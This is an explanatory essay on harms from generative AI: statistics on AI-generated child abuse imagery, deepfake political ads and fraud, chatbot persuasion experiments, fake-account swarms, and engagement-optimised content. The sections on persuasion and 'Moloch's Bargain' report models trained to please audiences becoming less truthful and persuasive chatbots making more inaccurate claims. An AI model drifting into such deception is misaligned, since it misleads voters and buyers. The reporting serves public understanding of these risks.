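### What the Internet Watch Foundation has found

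Grok's pictures were easy to count because they were public. Most sexual images of children circulate in places that are much harder to observe, and the best-known figures come from hotlines. According to IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026), its analysts identified 8,029 AI-generated images and videos of realistic child sexual abuse in 2025, 14% more than in 2024. That modest rise is the net result of two large changes in opposite directions. In this table, the 2024 figures for still images and for the total come from subtracting IWF's 2025 figures from its two-year total of 15,036.

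| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Still images | 6,994 | 4,586 |
| Videos | 13 | 3,443 |
| Total | 7,007 | 8,029 |

AI-generated abuse videos increased 260-fold, while still images fell by about a third. Several video models that anyone could download came out in 2025, and IWF's analysts think offenders switched from making pictures to videos. The AI videos were also more extreme than other abuse videos. UK law's most serious category, which includes material showing acts such as rape or sexual torture of children, accounted for 65% of the AI videos and 43% of the others.

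The fall in stills didn't last. In October, IWF (2026) announced that it had found more AI images in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) gives the counts as 6,310 for the first half of 2026 and 4,512 for 2025, though IWF's own page gives 4,586 for 2025. If the second half of 2026 is similar, the year will end with about 1.8 times as many stills as 2024.

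AI material is nevertheless a small part of what IWF finds. IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* says it made up about 1% of the 449,298 abuse images that analysts recorded in 2025. Realistic AI material appeared in 491 reports that year, each usually a web page or post that may contain many images. CBS News' *AI videos of child sexual abuse surged to record highs in 2025* (2026) says IWF responded to more than 300,000 reports containing child sexual abuse material in 2025, which makes the AI share of reports even smaller, at roughly one in 600.

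These numbers measure what a hotline found, which depends on where its analysts searched and what the public reported. The count can jump when analysts discover one large forum, even if offenders are no more active. The 1% share may also be too low. Analysts sometimes recognise an AI image only because they know the child in it and know that the scene never happened, so they have probably recorded some convincing fakes of other children as photographs. They also can't see images that people make on their own computers and share through encrypted messages.

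Children's reports are better evidence about pictures made to hurt somebody. Report Remove, which IWF runs with the helpline Childline, lets British under-18s ask for sexual images of themselves to be taken down. According to IWF's *Hundreds of British under-18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves* (2026), in the first half of 2026 the service received 420 reports in which the child believed at least some of the imagery was fake, compared with 397 in all of 2025. IWF confirmed that 268 of the 420 involved illegal imagery, up from 221 the year before.

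Reports of fakes were therefore arriving at about twice the previous year's rate. Some of these reports involve ordinary photo editing rather than AI, and the child may be mistaken about whether a picture is fake. The service has let children flag suspected fakes only since 2025, so reports may have risen partly because more children learned of the option. Its reports of sexual extortion also rose steeply in 2026, so part of the increase may reflect a general rise in abuse or in reporting. But the count probably misses many children who are too ashamed to contact anybody.

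### A million reports about nothing

NCMEC, the US clearing house for reports of child exploitation, received 4,700 reports linked to generative AI in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. Treating these reports as a count of AI-generated abuse images would give a badly misleading picture of how fast such images are increasing.

About 1.1 million of the 2025 reports came from Amazon, which scanned public web pages for abuse images before using the pages to train its AI. The reports concerned suspected images already on the web, not necessarily ones made by AI. People at Amazon reviewed the reports and found that 99.6% were false alarms. The company withdrew 1,093,671 of them, leaving 4,376 verified cases. As with the moderation software described earlier, abuse images were so rare in the material scanned that false alarms far outnumbered real finds.

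Stanford CIS, an internet law centre, blames the confusion largely on one ambiguous checkbox on NCMEC's reporting form. Companies ticked it for new AI images, but also for old images in training data and for typed requests that a chatbot had refused. Techdirt's *Six Months Of ‘AI CSAM Crisis’ Headlines Were Based On Misleading Data* says nearly 80% of the "generative AI" reports in the first half of 2025 involved no AI-generated abuse material.

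Of the roughly 400,000 reports that didn't come from Amazon, a little over 7,000 concerned users who had made or possessed AI-generated abuse images. More than 30,000 others concerned attempts to make them by uploading a file. EconoTimes' *U.S. CyberTipline Logged More Than 400,000 AI-Linked Reports in 2025* (2026) reports that over 200,000 had too little detail for NCMEC to tell what part AI had played. NCMEC says it received 21.3 million reports of all kinds in 2025, so the clear cases of making or possessing AI material were about one in 3,000. It has also identified more than 275 real children as direct victims in cases involving AI-generated abuse material over 2024 and 2025.

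The American and British figures both suggest that AI-generated abuse material has grown quickly from almost nothing but is still much rarer than photographs and videos of real abuse.

### The injury to the people shown

When one girl was 14, her classmates used a nudify app on her photo. She said the fake image "has the same shame and the same guilt as a real photo". Childline's counsellors hear from children who are frightened and don't know where to turn. Other children have told the IWF they were terrified that an extortionist would send a fake nude to their parents or friends. Blackmailers used to need a real intimate picture, which they got by deceiving the child, but now an ordinary selfie can be enough.

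The fear also affects girls who have never been targeted. The Children's Commissioner for England found that some post less online to protect themselves, and compared this with avoiding walking home alone at night. In a 2024 Girlguiding survey, 59% of girls and young women aged 11 to 21 worried that someone might use AI to fake images of them or impersonate them. This worry may reflect news coverage as much as danger, but withdrawing from public life harms girls even if nobody ever fakes an image of them. In the IWF's 2025 data, girls appeared in 97% of the AI images for which analysts recorded the child's sex.

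Survivors of earlier abuse can suffer again. One survivor, whom the IWF calls Olivia, was abused by a man she trusted between the ages of three and eight. Recordings of the abuse still circulate, and although she is now in her twenties, offenders use them to make new images of her as a child. Another survivor, Megan, feared that altered images would make it look as though she had enjoyed the abuse.

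A 2017 survey by the Canadian Centre for Child Protection helps explain why such images do lasting damage. Nearly 70% of the survivors who answered constantly feared being recognised by someone who had seen the images, and 30% already had been. But these survivors had also been physically abused, so the percentages can't simply be applied to a girl whose classmates faked a picture of her. The testimony is strong evidence that fakes can hurt deeply, but we can't tell from it how many victims recover quickly.

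Pictures of Olivia or of a classmate have real victims. Some people argue that a wholly invented image has none, and might even keep offenders away from real children. IWF says there is no evidence that synthetic images reduce offending, and believes they make it more likely. It cites a 2021 survey of 5,171 dark-web users, 37% of whom said they had sought contact with children after viewing abuse images. The survey predates the current AI tools and had no comparison group, and people inclined to approach children may also be more inclined to view such images. The survey gives good reason to doubt that these images are a safe outlet, but it doesn't establish how much offending they cause.

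Fakes can also protect people who have abused real children. IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026) describes offenders who claim that genuine recordings were AI-generated and that no real child was involved.

### How much of this is the old pattern?

On the dark web, makers of this material gain status much as members of 764 do. IWF found that they mostly share their work for free with admirers, and one had received more than 3,000 thanks on a single forum. This recognition comes from other users and doesn't depend on engagement-based ranking.

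X's ranking may have spread Grok's pictures further. It counts replies, so even the woman's demand that Grok delete her picture would have added to the picture's engagement. On 6 January, the company's head of product announced that a four-day surge in traffic had brought the highest engagement in X's history, but did not mention Grok's pictures. The timing suggests that they contributed, though other news that month may have mattered more. Neither the Times nor CCDH measured how many people saw the pictures or how far ranking spread them.

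Reach matters less in schools, because a fake nude can hurt a girl without a large audience. There, a platform may contribute most before the image is made, by showing a boy an ad for the app that makes it.

Imitation was probably the most important factor in the Grok episode. Grok's output rose from about 35,000 images a day to about 490,000 after Musk's posts. The editing feature was only two days old, so some of the increase would have happened anyway as people discovered it. But every request was public, and anyone who saw one learned that Grok would comply and that other people found it funny. Many dark-web offenders avoided Grok because they thought using a mainstream platform could get them arrested. This suggests that much of the surge came from people who would never have joined a forum for such images, though the counts don't identify the users.

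X responded after 10 or 11 days and imposed the fuller restriction after 16, much faster than Facebook in Myanmar, which took years. But at CCDH's estimated rate, each day of delay meant about 270,000 more sexualized images. Nudify apps had existed for six years, so X had good reason to expect this use and could have blocked it before launch. Removing the images afterwards was harder. On 15 January, 29 of the 101 sexualized images of children in CCDH's sample were still up on X, including the altered school selfie. Even after X removed a post, anyone with the image's direct address could still open it.

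## Has generative AI made political deception and fraud worse?

Unlike fake nudes, political fakes and scams usually have to convince people before they do harm, so the number in circulation is a poor measure of the damage. In January 2024, with elections due in dozens of countries, the World Economic Forum ranked misinformation and disinformation as the world's most severe short-term risk and warned that AI was amplifying the risk. People had raised similar alarms when OpenAI announced GPT-2 in 2019 and when Meta released LLaMA in 2023. As early as 1912, a US bill would have made it a crime to edit a photo without the subject's consent.

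### The elections of 2024

That same month, the warnings seemed to come true when voters in New Hampshire got phone calls in which a clone of President Joe Biden's voice urged them not to vote in the primary. PolitiFact's *Not the AI election* reports that a street magician made the recording in 20 minutes for $1 while working for a political consultant, whom regulators fined $6 million. According to The Daily Beast's *Deepfakes Haven’t Destroyed Democracy*, election officials saw no discernible effect on turnout, which was the highest in years. The calls may still have kept a few people at home, but there was no sign of the mass deception that forecasters had feared.

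In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan reviewed all 78 cases of AI use that WIRED had collected from elections around the world in 2024. Half involved no attempt to deceive. For instance, journalists in Venezuela used AI presenters to avoid government reprisals, and a Californian candidate with laryngitis spoke through a clone of his own voice. For each of the 39 deceptive cases, Kapoor and Narayanan estimated that someone could have made similar content without AI for a few hundred dollars at most.

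The News Literacy Project, which catalogues false claims, found that misleading edits made without AI, often called cheap fakes, appeared seven times as often as AI-generated content in the US election. One slowed down Kamala Harris's speech so that she seemed to slur her words.

A list of 78 cases from a year of elections is surely incomplete, and the price of a fake doesn't show how many voters believed it. But other evidence supports the same conclusion. According to VICE's *Did AI Deepfakes Change the 2024 US Election*, the Alan Turing Institute found only 27 pieces of AI-generated content that went viral during that year's European elections, and they mostly reached people who already agreed with them. Two of the biggest falsehoods in the last weeks of the US campaign were about immigrants eating pets and the government's response to hurricanes, and Schneier told PolitiFact that AI drove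 neither of them.

### From $50,000 to $187 million

Fakes had little visible effect in 2025 either. Days before Ireland's presidential election that October, a fake television bulletin showed Catherine Connolly pulling out of the race. She won with about 63% of the vote. In New York, Andrew Cuomo's unsuccessful campaign for mayor used AI openly. His spokesman Rich Azzopardi told NOTUS that the campaign had wanted "an uncanny valley of cartoonishness" to stand out from conventional ads.

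AI-generated ads became a regular part of American campaigning in 2026. Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) counted 33 by May and 164 by early September. By 11 October the project had found 220, which had cost more than $137 million to run, according to *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026). The project had found less than $50,000 of such spending in the 2024 campaigns. Spending for the midterms reached $187 million in total, and 90% of the ads came from Republican-affiliated groups, according to *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026).

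These totals are too low, because researchers often can't tell whether an ad used AI, and about 70% of the AI ads they identified had no label. But the totals overstate the amount of deception, because an ad counted even if AI had supplied only a stock shot of a handshake. Most of the money paid for showing the ads, which fits the argument that distribution costs more than production. AdImpact, the firm whose spending estimates the project uses, forecast in 2025 that political advertisers would spend about $10.8 billion over the two-year cycle. Spending on the known AI ads would be less than 2% of that.

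Some of the ads were plainly deceptive. In the Texas Senate race, the Republican Ken Paxton ran one in which a fake version of his opponent, James Talarico, wrote in a Bible with a crayon and gave an invented speech about God and gender. An ad from a group called Citizens for Sanity showed a fake Talarico calling Jesus "a radical feminist". Facebook displayed that group's AI ads about 1.4 million times, according to PolitiFact, though that count can include repeat displays to the same person. In another ad, a fake Talarico read out tweets. A critic quoted by KION said that even if the tweets were real, watching the candidate read them "lands differently". In Kentucky, an ad showed the Republican congressman Thomas Massie holding hands with two left-wing Democrats and checking into a hotel with them.

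Talarico won his election, while Massie and Senator John Cornyn lost their primaries. Paxton's campaign had shown Cornyn dancing in another fake. *Why deepfake political ads are fooling older Americans* (McLaughlin, 2026) reports that Massie feared older voters would believe the hotel scene, but his opponent also had Donald Trump's backing, which may have mattered far more. In California, Spencer Pratt appeared as Batman and Steve Hilton as a gladiator, and both lost (Amos, 2026, *Campaigns spent millions on AI in election advertising*). After the midterms, *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (Javaid, 2026) reported that Republican strategists thought campaigns were still learning how to use the technology. The president's party usually does badly in midterms, so Republican losses can't show whether the ads worked.

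Experiments isolate the effect of an ad better. Researchers in the United States and the Netherlands found that deepfakes damaged a politician's reputation even among viewers who realised the videos were fake, according to PsyPost's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations*. A Utah Valley University study found that deepfakes swayed people about as much as real videos did, according to KSL's *AI deepfake media can sway public opinion as effectively as real media*. Neither result implies a large effect on an election, because real political ads have little effect. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck found small effects across 59 experiments, whatever the message, sender or audience.

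FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* suggests that campaigns may make AI ads for online influencers who already like the candidate and will share them, rather than for undecided voters. This sharing can bring in donations and followers. Overall, generative AI has made fabricated attacks on candidates much more common in the United States. There is no good evidence that it has changed the result of an election, but a tiny effect could decide a very close race unnoticed.

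### How far a conversation moves opinions

Unlike an ad, a chatbot can answer a person's objections. To measure how much difference this makes, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with language models instructed to argue for a particular position. Participants rated their agreement with that position from 0 to 100 before and after. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average and moved opinions by 9.4 points compared with a control group. A 200-word message written by GPT-4o moved people by about 7 points, and a conversation with the same model moved them by about 10.

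A month later, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained, so an initial shift of 10 points would have shrunk to about 4.

The models were most persuasive when they offered a lot of information. Instructions to focus on facts and evidence raised the effect from 8.3 to 10.6 points, while tailoring arguments to the individual added only 0.4. The researchers also trained a second model to predict which of at least 12 possible replies would sway the participant most. Choosing replies this way made a small, freely available model about as persuasive as one version of GPT-4o, so a propagandist may not need the most powerful systems.

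But the most persuasive models were also less accurate. The table compares the average conversation with an estimate for the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions.

| | Average | Most persuasive |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in opinion, all participants | 9.4 points | 15.9 points |
| Shift among people who had disagreed | 15.2 points | 26.5 points |
| Factual claims per conversation | 5.6 | 22.1 |
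| Share of claims that were inaccurate | 16.0% | 29.7% |

This works out at between six and seven inaccurate claims per conversation for the most persuasive combinations, compared with about one on average. The inaccuracies were probably a side effect, because when the researchers told one model to make up information, it produced more false claims but didn't become more persuasive. David Rand, who worked on the study, similarly said in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* that lies are not "more compelling than truth". The inaccuracies likely appear because a model pushed to supply 20 facts runs out of good ones.

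Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, studied real elections. About 2,300 Americans talked to a model that supported either Harris or Trump in the run-up to the 2024 vote. On a 100-point scale, the pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her, and the pro-Trump model moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. In Canada and Poland in 2025, opposition voters moved by about 10 points. Americans may have moved less because nearly all already had a firm opinion of Trump. About a third of the effect lasted more than a month.

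In all three countries, the models that argued for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims. They did so despite instructions to remain truthful, according to commentary quoted by Nature Asia (2025). A chatbot could mislead voters more when arguing for one side than for the other, even if its maker wanted it to be fair.

These experiments used models that are now old. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) has since found that AI can be more persuasive than even human experts in written conversations.

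### A paid participant and a scrolling user

The people in these studies had agreed to take part and knew that they would be discussing politics. Hackenburg and colleagues paid a fixed fee that required only two exchanges, but participants completed seven on average, so they evidently found the conversation interesting. However, they had already set aside time for a survey, and they weren't being offered alternatives such as a football clip or a message from a friend.

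Suppose a political chatbot replies to posts that 1 million people see. If 1% of them answer it and a tenth of those keep talking for nine minutes, it has 1,000 full conversations. If each conversation shifts a person's view by 9.4 points, the average shift across the million people is less than 0.01 points. These 1,000 people would probably be unusually interested in politics and harder to persuade. Outside a survey, they would then hear from the other side, and some would never vote.

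People who ask a chatbot about an election are more like the participants, because they choose to pay attention to it. Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026) cites a survey in which one in five American voters planned to use AI to research a race, though only 1% considered it their most credible source. Advisers have begun helping candidates influence what chatbots tell these voters. The concern here is that the company running the chatbot, or anyone who can influence its sources, may slant the answers, which can happen without a social platform.

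AI has become much better at persuading people who are willing to listen to it. It is unknown whether AI has changed the opinions of a whole electorate, but a large effect so far is unlikely because people's attention is hard to hold.

### Networks of invented people

AI accounts might also influence people who never talk to them. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (2025), later published in *Science*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues warn of "swarms" of AI-controlled accounts. These accounts have lasting identities and memories, vary their wording while pursuing a common goal, and adapt to people's reactions. They need little human supervision and can work across several platforms.

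The main fear is false consensus. People judge what is normal or sensible partly by what others seem to think. If one person runs 50 accounts with different jobs, accents and politics, and they all reach the same conclusion, a reader may take them for 50 independent opinions. Schroeder and colleagues say this could happen where platforms reward coordinated posting, but they don't predict it will happen everywhere.

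A swarm of fake accounts could influence people without going viral. If a post about a local planning dispute attracts only 30 replies, 20 invented residents could make a minority view look like the town's opinion. A swarm could also wear down a journalist with abuse that looks spontaneous. Such small operations avoid much of the work of distribution because they post where their intended audience is already reading.

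Simple versions already exist. In CJR's *Mindless Reply* (2024), the researcher Renée DiResta said that the most common AI-generated fake account on X was the "reply guy", which echoes other people's posts and can make a view look more popular than it is. In 2025 Anthropic reported that a commercial operation had used its model Claude to run more than 100 fake political accounts and to decide when they should like, share or comment on posts. The accounts interacted with tens of thousands of real accounts, but none of their posts went viral.

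Also in 2025, it emerged that University of Zurich researchers had secretly posted over 1,700 AI-written comments in a Reddit community where people invite others to change their minds. The accounts' invented identities included a trauma counsellor and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. The episode showed that fake personas can take part in a real discussion for months. But members join that community to be persuaded, so the episode is weaker evidence about ordinary users.

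Some fake personas operate outside social platforms. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that Iranian operatives had used ChatGPT to create seven fake reporters and place almost 100 fabricated stories in small and medium-sized news outlets (Ahmed, 2026, *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*). Publication in legitimate outlets gave the stories an audience and some credibility. Schroeder and colleagues describe Pravda, a pro-Kremlin network that copies articles across hundreds of sites few people visit. They infer that the network is meant for the software that gathers training text for AI models.

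None of these operations clearly meets the full definition of a swarm, and nobody has shown that any of them changed public opinion. The known cases are those that companies caught or researchers admitted running. A successful network would be less likely to be discovered, so the lack of one among the known cases is only weak evidence that none exists.

### The liar's dividend

The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron coined the term "liar's dividend" for the advantage people gain by dismissing genuine recordings as fake. Politicians have tried this. In August 2024 Trump falsely claimed that a photo of a large crowd waiting for Harris at Detroit's airport was AI-generated, although thousands of people had been there. In September 2025 he said a video of someone throwing objects out of a White House window was probably AI, after his own press office had indicated it was real. He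 added that if something really bad happened, he might have to blame AI.

Kaylyn Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested whether such denials work. In five experiments, they showed over 15,000 American adults reports of real political scandals, followed by invented responses from the politician. In some, the politician claimed the story was false and that nobody could know what to believe any more. In others, the politician blamed opponents for making it up. Both kinds of denial won back some support, including from people in the other party, and worked better than apologising or staying silent.

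The denials worked against written reports but mostly failed against video, and they didn't reduce people's general trust in the media. The video result is reassuring but may be out of date, because the experiments took place before convincing video generators were widely available. Participants presumably treated footage as strong evidence. As people learn how easy it is to fake, denials might start to work as well against video as against written reports.

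Walker (2026) reports in *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election* that the legal scholar Nathaniel Persily worries more about false denials than about the fakes themselves. Checking is also getting harder. Ahmed's colleagues at the Brennan Center, a US policy institute, found in 2026 that most chatbots could not recognise AI-generated images, audio or video, even when they had made it themselves. A voter who asks a chatbot whether a clip is real may get a confident wrong answer. Travis Ridout of the Wesleyan Media Project fears that voters will give up and believe nothing. Simon and Altay add that alarm about AI in elections could itself reduce trust in democracy.

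On this evidence, politicians can benefit from false denials, and AI has given them a more convenient one. But they already used "fake news" for the same purpose, and no study has shown that denials succeed more often now than before.

### Cloned voices and faces

Early in 2024, an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, got an email about a secret transaction and suspected a scam. The employee then joined a video call with deepfakes of the company's chief financial officer and other colleagues. Seeing several familiar faces seemed to settle the employee's doubts, and the employee sent the fraudsters about $25 million in 15 transfers. Calling the real finance chief on a known number would probably have exposed the fraud.

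Cloning a voice can take only a few seconds of audio, and many people have posted that much online. Kapoor and Narayanan set aside four videos in the WIRED collection that used politicians' faces for financial scams, reasoning that scams work differently from political misinformation. A more polished fake may add little to a lie that partisans already want to believe, but it can determine whether someone sends money to a stranger.

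AI still appears to account for a small share of the losses in official figures. Victims reported losses of nearly $21 billion to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center in 2025, up from $16.6 billion in 2024. The FBI linked about 22,000 complaints and $893 million in losses, roughly 4% of the total, to AI. Even if none of that money would have been lost without AI, it would account for only about a fifth of the increase.

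The true share could be much higher, since victims rarely know whether software wrote the messages they received, and many never report the crime. But a scammer who uses AI to write an email may only be saving time on a fraud that would have happened anyway. Generative AI has almost certainly made fraud worse, and the evidence of real losses is stronger for fraud than for any of the political harms, but most reported fraud can't yet be attributed to AI.

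### Meta's income from scam ads

A scammer who fakes a celebrity's endorsement of an investment still has to find people who will fall for it, and a platform's advertising system can help find them. In November 2025, Reuters reported on internal documents from late 2024 in which Meta projected that about 10% of its revenue that year, or $16 billion, would come from ads for scams and banned goods. In one document, Meta estimated that its platforms showed users 15 billion "higher risk" scam ads a day.

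According to Reuters, Meta banned advertisers only if its software was at least 95% certain that they were committing fraud. Under that rule, if 100 advertisers each had a 90% chance of being fraudulent, all 100 would stay, even though about 90 of them would be swindlers. Meta charged suspicious advertisers more, which was supposed to discourage them but also meant that it earned more from each ad they still bought. People who clicked on a scam ad, the users most likely to lose money, were likely to see more of them because the system, like an engagement-ranked feed, treated the click as a sign of interest.

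Meta replied that the 10% estimate was "rough and overly-inclusive" and covered many legitimate ads, and that the documents gave a selective view of its efforts against fraud. The projection doesn't separate ads made with AI from the rest. But Meta clearly knew that it was earning a great deal from scammers, and its Oversight Board had criticised it that June for leaving up a deepfake ad of the footballer Ronaldo Nazário. The documents also show that in early 2025 Meta did not allow the team that vetted questionable advertisers to take action that would cost the company more than 0.15% of its total revenue.

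## What happens when software makes the posts as well as ranking them?

A ranked feed can promote only what somebody has already made. If nobody has posted a false story about a local crime, the software can't recommend one, even if it would attract many comments. Generative AI removes that limit, because a program can write posts to suit what the ranking promotes and check within hours which ones worked.

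### Generate, measure, keep, repeat

An operator asks a model for several versions of a post, publishes them, and counts the likes, comments and shares each gets. The operator then shows the model the most successful versions and asks for more like them. News sites have long tested headlines in a similar way, but a person had to write each version, so they tried only a few.

This process can produce lies even if nobody asks for them. Say that 5% of a model's drafts contain a false detail, that drafts compete in pairs, and that a false draft beats a true one 60% of the time. If q is the share of false drafts and w is a false draft's chance of beating a true one, the share of false drafts among the winners is:

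new share = q² + 2q(1 − q)w

The first term covers pairs in which both drafts are false, and the second covers mixed pairs that the false draft wins. One round raises the share of false drafts from 5% to about 6%. If every new batch resembles the previous winners, the share reaches about 25% after ten rounds. But if readers dislike the false details and the false draft wins only 40% of mixed pairs, the share falls to about 0.6% after ten rounds. Whether the posts become more or less truthful depends on what the audience prefers.

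People can run this process by hand, checking how posts perform and deciding what to post next, and many do it for money. A developer can also train a model directly on an audience's choices, which changes how the model writes from then on.

### Facebook pages run for profit

*How Spammers and Scammers Leverage AI-Generated Images on Facebook for Audience Growth* (DiResta and Goldstein, 2024) studied 120 Facebook pages that had each posted at least 50 AI-generated images. The median page had 71,000 followers. One picture of a kitchen got 40 million views and was among the 20 most viewed posts on Facebook in the third quarter of 2023. Another picture, captioned "Made it with my own hands!", showed Jesus as a crab worshipped by other crabs and got 209,000 reactions, comments and shares.

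The caption made no sense there, but it was popular. Other pages used versions of it under pictures of invented people with invented carvings and drawings, and commenters congratulated the supposed artists. Several older pages had mostly posted clickbait links before they switched to AI images and began posting more often. Page operators seem to have copied whatever got a response, although DiResta and Goldstein didn't observe anyone choosing between versions.

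Many pages used the first comment to link to a website full of ads. Others pretended to sell the objects in the pictures or tried to get personal details from commenters. Some operators had stolen their pages. One page belonged to a touring band and had about 9,400 followers until late December 2023, when it became "Life Nature". It gained more than 300,000 followers in a week, many of them presumably fake.

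Facebook's feed probably helped these pages. Between the second quarter of 2021 and the third quarter of 2023, recommended posts from sources that users didn't follow rose from 8% to 24% of feed views. After looking at AI images for their research, DiResta and Goldstein began to see more of them in their own feeds. Their study shows that such images could reach a huge audience, but not how common the images were, because DiResta and Goldstein chose pages that posted a lot of them.

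### Models trained to win

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained models directly on an audience's choices. They had two small, freely available language models, Qwen and Llama, write sales pitches for products, campaign statements for politicians, and social media posts about news articles. A model wrote two drafts for each product, politician or article. GPT-4o mini then simulated twenty people, each with a different biography, who said which draft they preferred and why.

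The researchers trained each model on the winning drafts. In one version of the training, the model also learned to predict the audience's reasons. Each trained model then competed against its original version on new material, while GPT-4o checked both models' writing for falsehoods and other problems. The table gives the results for the training that included the audience's reasons.

| Task and model | Contests won by the trained model | Problem | Before training | After training |
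|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | Misrepresentation | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresentation | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | Disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.8% | 5.5% |

The trained models won slightly more contests and usually became less truthful, even though they were instructed to stick to the facts. Populist rhetoric also rose, from 26.7% to 29.9% of Qwen's campaign statements and from 23.0% to 25.0% of Llama's.

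The largest increase was in Qwen's social media posts, where disinformation rose by 188.6%, from about 17 posts in 1,024 to about 49. Some of the errors were small. When an article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing in the Pakistani city of Quetta, a trained model wrote that there had been 80. In a sales pitch, a trained model described a watch case as silicone when the product description hadn't mentioned silicone.

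Llama's social media posts became both more popular and more accurate, so posts can win an audience without deceiving it. The results also depended on the audience. When El and Zou repeated the experiment with simulated people who had an age, sex, education and income but no biography, misrepresentation in sales and populism in campaign statements again rose by nearly a fifth on average. Election disinformation did not change on average, and disinformation on social media rose in only one of the four combinations of model and training method.

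To test whether real people shared the simulated audience's tastes, the researchers showed people pairs of product descriptions, one written by the trained version of Llama and one by the original. People chose the trained model's description in 56.2% of 925 comparisons, very close to the simulated result. But this test covered only sales, and nobody had to spend money. Real users can also look up a claim and complain if it is false, which might make lying less successful.

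The experiment is good evidence that training a model to please an audience can make it less honest as a side effect. Hackenburg and colleagues, who tested chatbots on real people, found that the most persuasive ones were also less accurate. It is much harder to say how large the effect would be on a real platform. When El and Zou tried to train one of OpenAI's models in the same way, the company's system rejected the election task, but they found no comparable restriction on sales or social media.

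### Counting generated posts

The often-quoted finding that AI wrote 41% of LinkedIn posts covers only posts of more than 250 words. It comes from Pangram, which sells software for detecting AI-written text. 404 Media's *LinkedIn and X Are Flooded With AI Spam, Browsing Data Suggests* reports that Pangram analysed about a million posts seen by users of its browser extension who had agreed to share their data. The Decoder gives the share of posts from April to June 2026 that the software judged to be entirely AI-written.

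| | 50 to 250 words | More than 250 words |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 30% | 41% |
| Medium | 28% | 31% |
| X | 9% | 29% |
| Reddit | 3% | 13% |
| Substack | 12% | 10% |

Pangram's chief executive, Max Spero, thinks the true shares are higher, because people who install an AI detector probably avoid accounts that post AI text. That is plausible, but these people may also differ from other users in ways that make the measured shares too high. Pangram also has a commercial interest in alarming numbers. Still, measuring what people saw is more useful than counting everything on the web, much of which nobody reads.

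Pew Research Center (2026), which used a Pangram model to analyse 490,000 web pages, warns that AI-detection software sometimes mistakes human writing for AI text and vice versa. Pangram estimates that it wrongly flags about one human text in 10,000. Even a 1% error rate would not change the LinkedIn figures much. But only about 2% of Reddit replies were flagged as AI, so at that rate around half of those flags would be false alarms.

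AI text that detectors miss is harder to measure. An operator can run drafts through a detector and publish only the ones that pass, so the counts are most likely to miss the people who try hardest to deceive. The counts also don't distinguish a spammer from someone who asked a chatbot to turn their own notes into a post.

### Half the uploads, very little of the listening

The music streaming service Deezer receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, as Wendel (2026) reports in *AI music toggle lets users filter content*. They make up more than half of all uploads on peak days but only 1–3% of streams. Deezer found that up to 85% of streams of AI tracks in 2025 were fraudulent. If that share still holds, genuine plays of AI music account for fewer than one stream in 200.

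Most of these tracks therefore don't need to please anyone. Fraudsters upload them and use bots to play them to collect royalties. WIPO, the UN agency for intellectual property, explains that streaming services pay royalties from a limited pool, so money that goes to fraudsters leaves less for real musicians. Deezer says it doesn't pay royalties on the fraudulent plays it detects.

Deezer's *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026) attributes AI music's low share of streams to the company's decision to keep detected AI tracks out of its recommendations and editorial playlists. New uploads also compete with decades of older music, so new songs by people would also get a smaller share of streams than of uploads. The low share therefore doesn't show that listeners have rejected AI music. The AI images on Facebook, which its feed did recommend, reached millions of people. How much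 attention generated content gets seems to depend more on whether a platform recommends it than on how much of it there is.

Deezer says its detector misses about two AI tracks in 1,000 and wrongly flags fewer than one human-made track in 10,000. On a day with 90,000 tracks of each kind, it would miss about 180 AI tracks and wrongly flag fewer than nine human-made ones. False alarms are few compared with correct flags because AI tracks are so common, whereas in the search for rare abuse images, false alarms outnumbered real finds. But Deezer's researchers acknowledged that the tool recognised songs only from certain generators and that people could get around it (Michigan Public, 2025). The company has since widened the tool's coverage, though a new generator could still push the number of missed tracks well above 180.

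### Two feeds of generated video

In autumn 2025, Meta and OpenAI each launched a feed of short AI-generated videos. In *Doomscrolling on Vibes, Meta's new AI slop feed*, Dorn (2025) asked whether TikTok's model could work "when nearly everyone involved is a bot". ("Slop" means low-effort AI content.) OpenAI's app, Sora, came out on 30 September. Users could make videos of themselves and let others put their likeness into new ones.

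Sora reached a million downloads in about a week and a half, faster than ChatGPT had, and was for a time the top free app on Apple's App Store. According to MacRumors' *OpenAI Discontinuing Sora AI Video App* (2026), interest faded partly because OpenAI stopped users from making videos of celebrities without their express consent, after criticism over deepfakes of both living and dead ones. OpenAI announced in March 2026 that it would close the app and did so on 26 April, according to its *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*.

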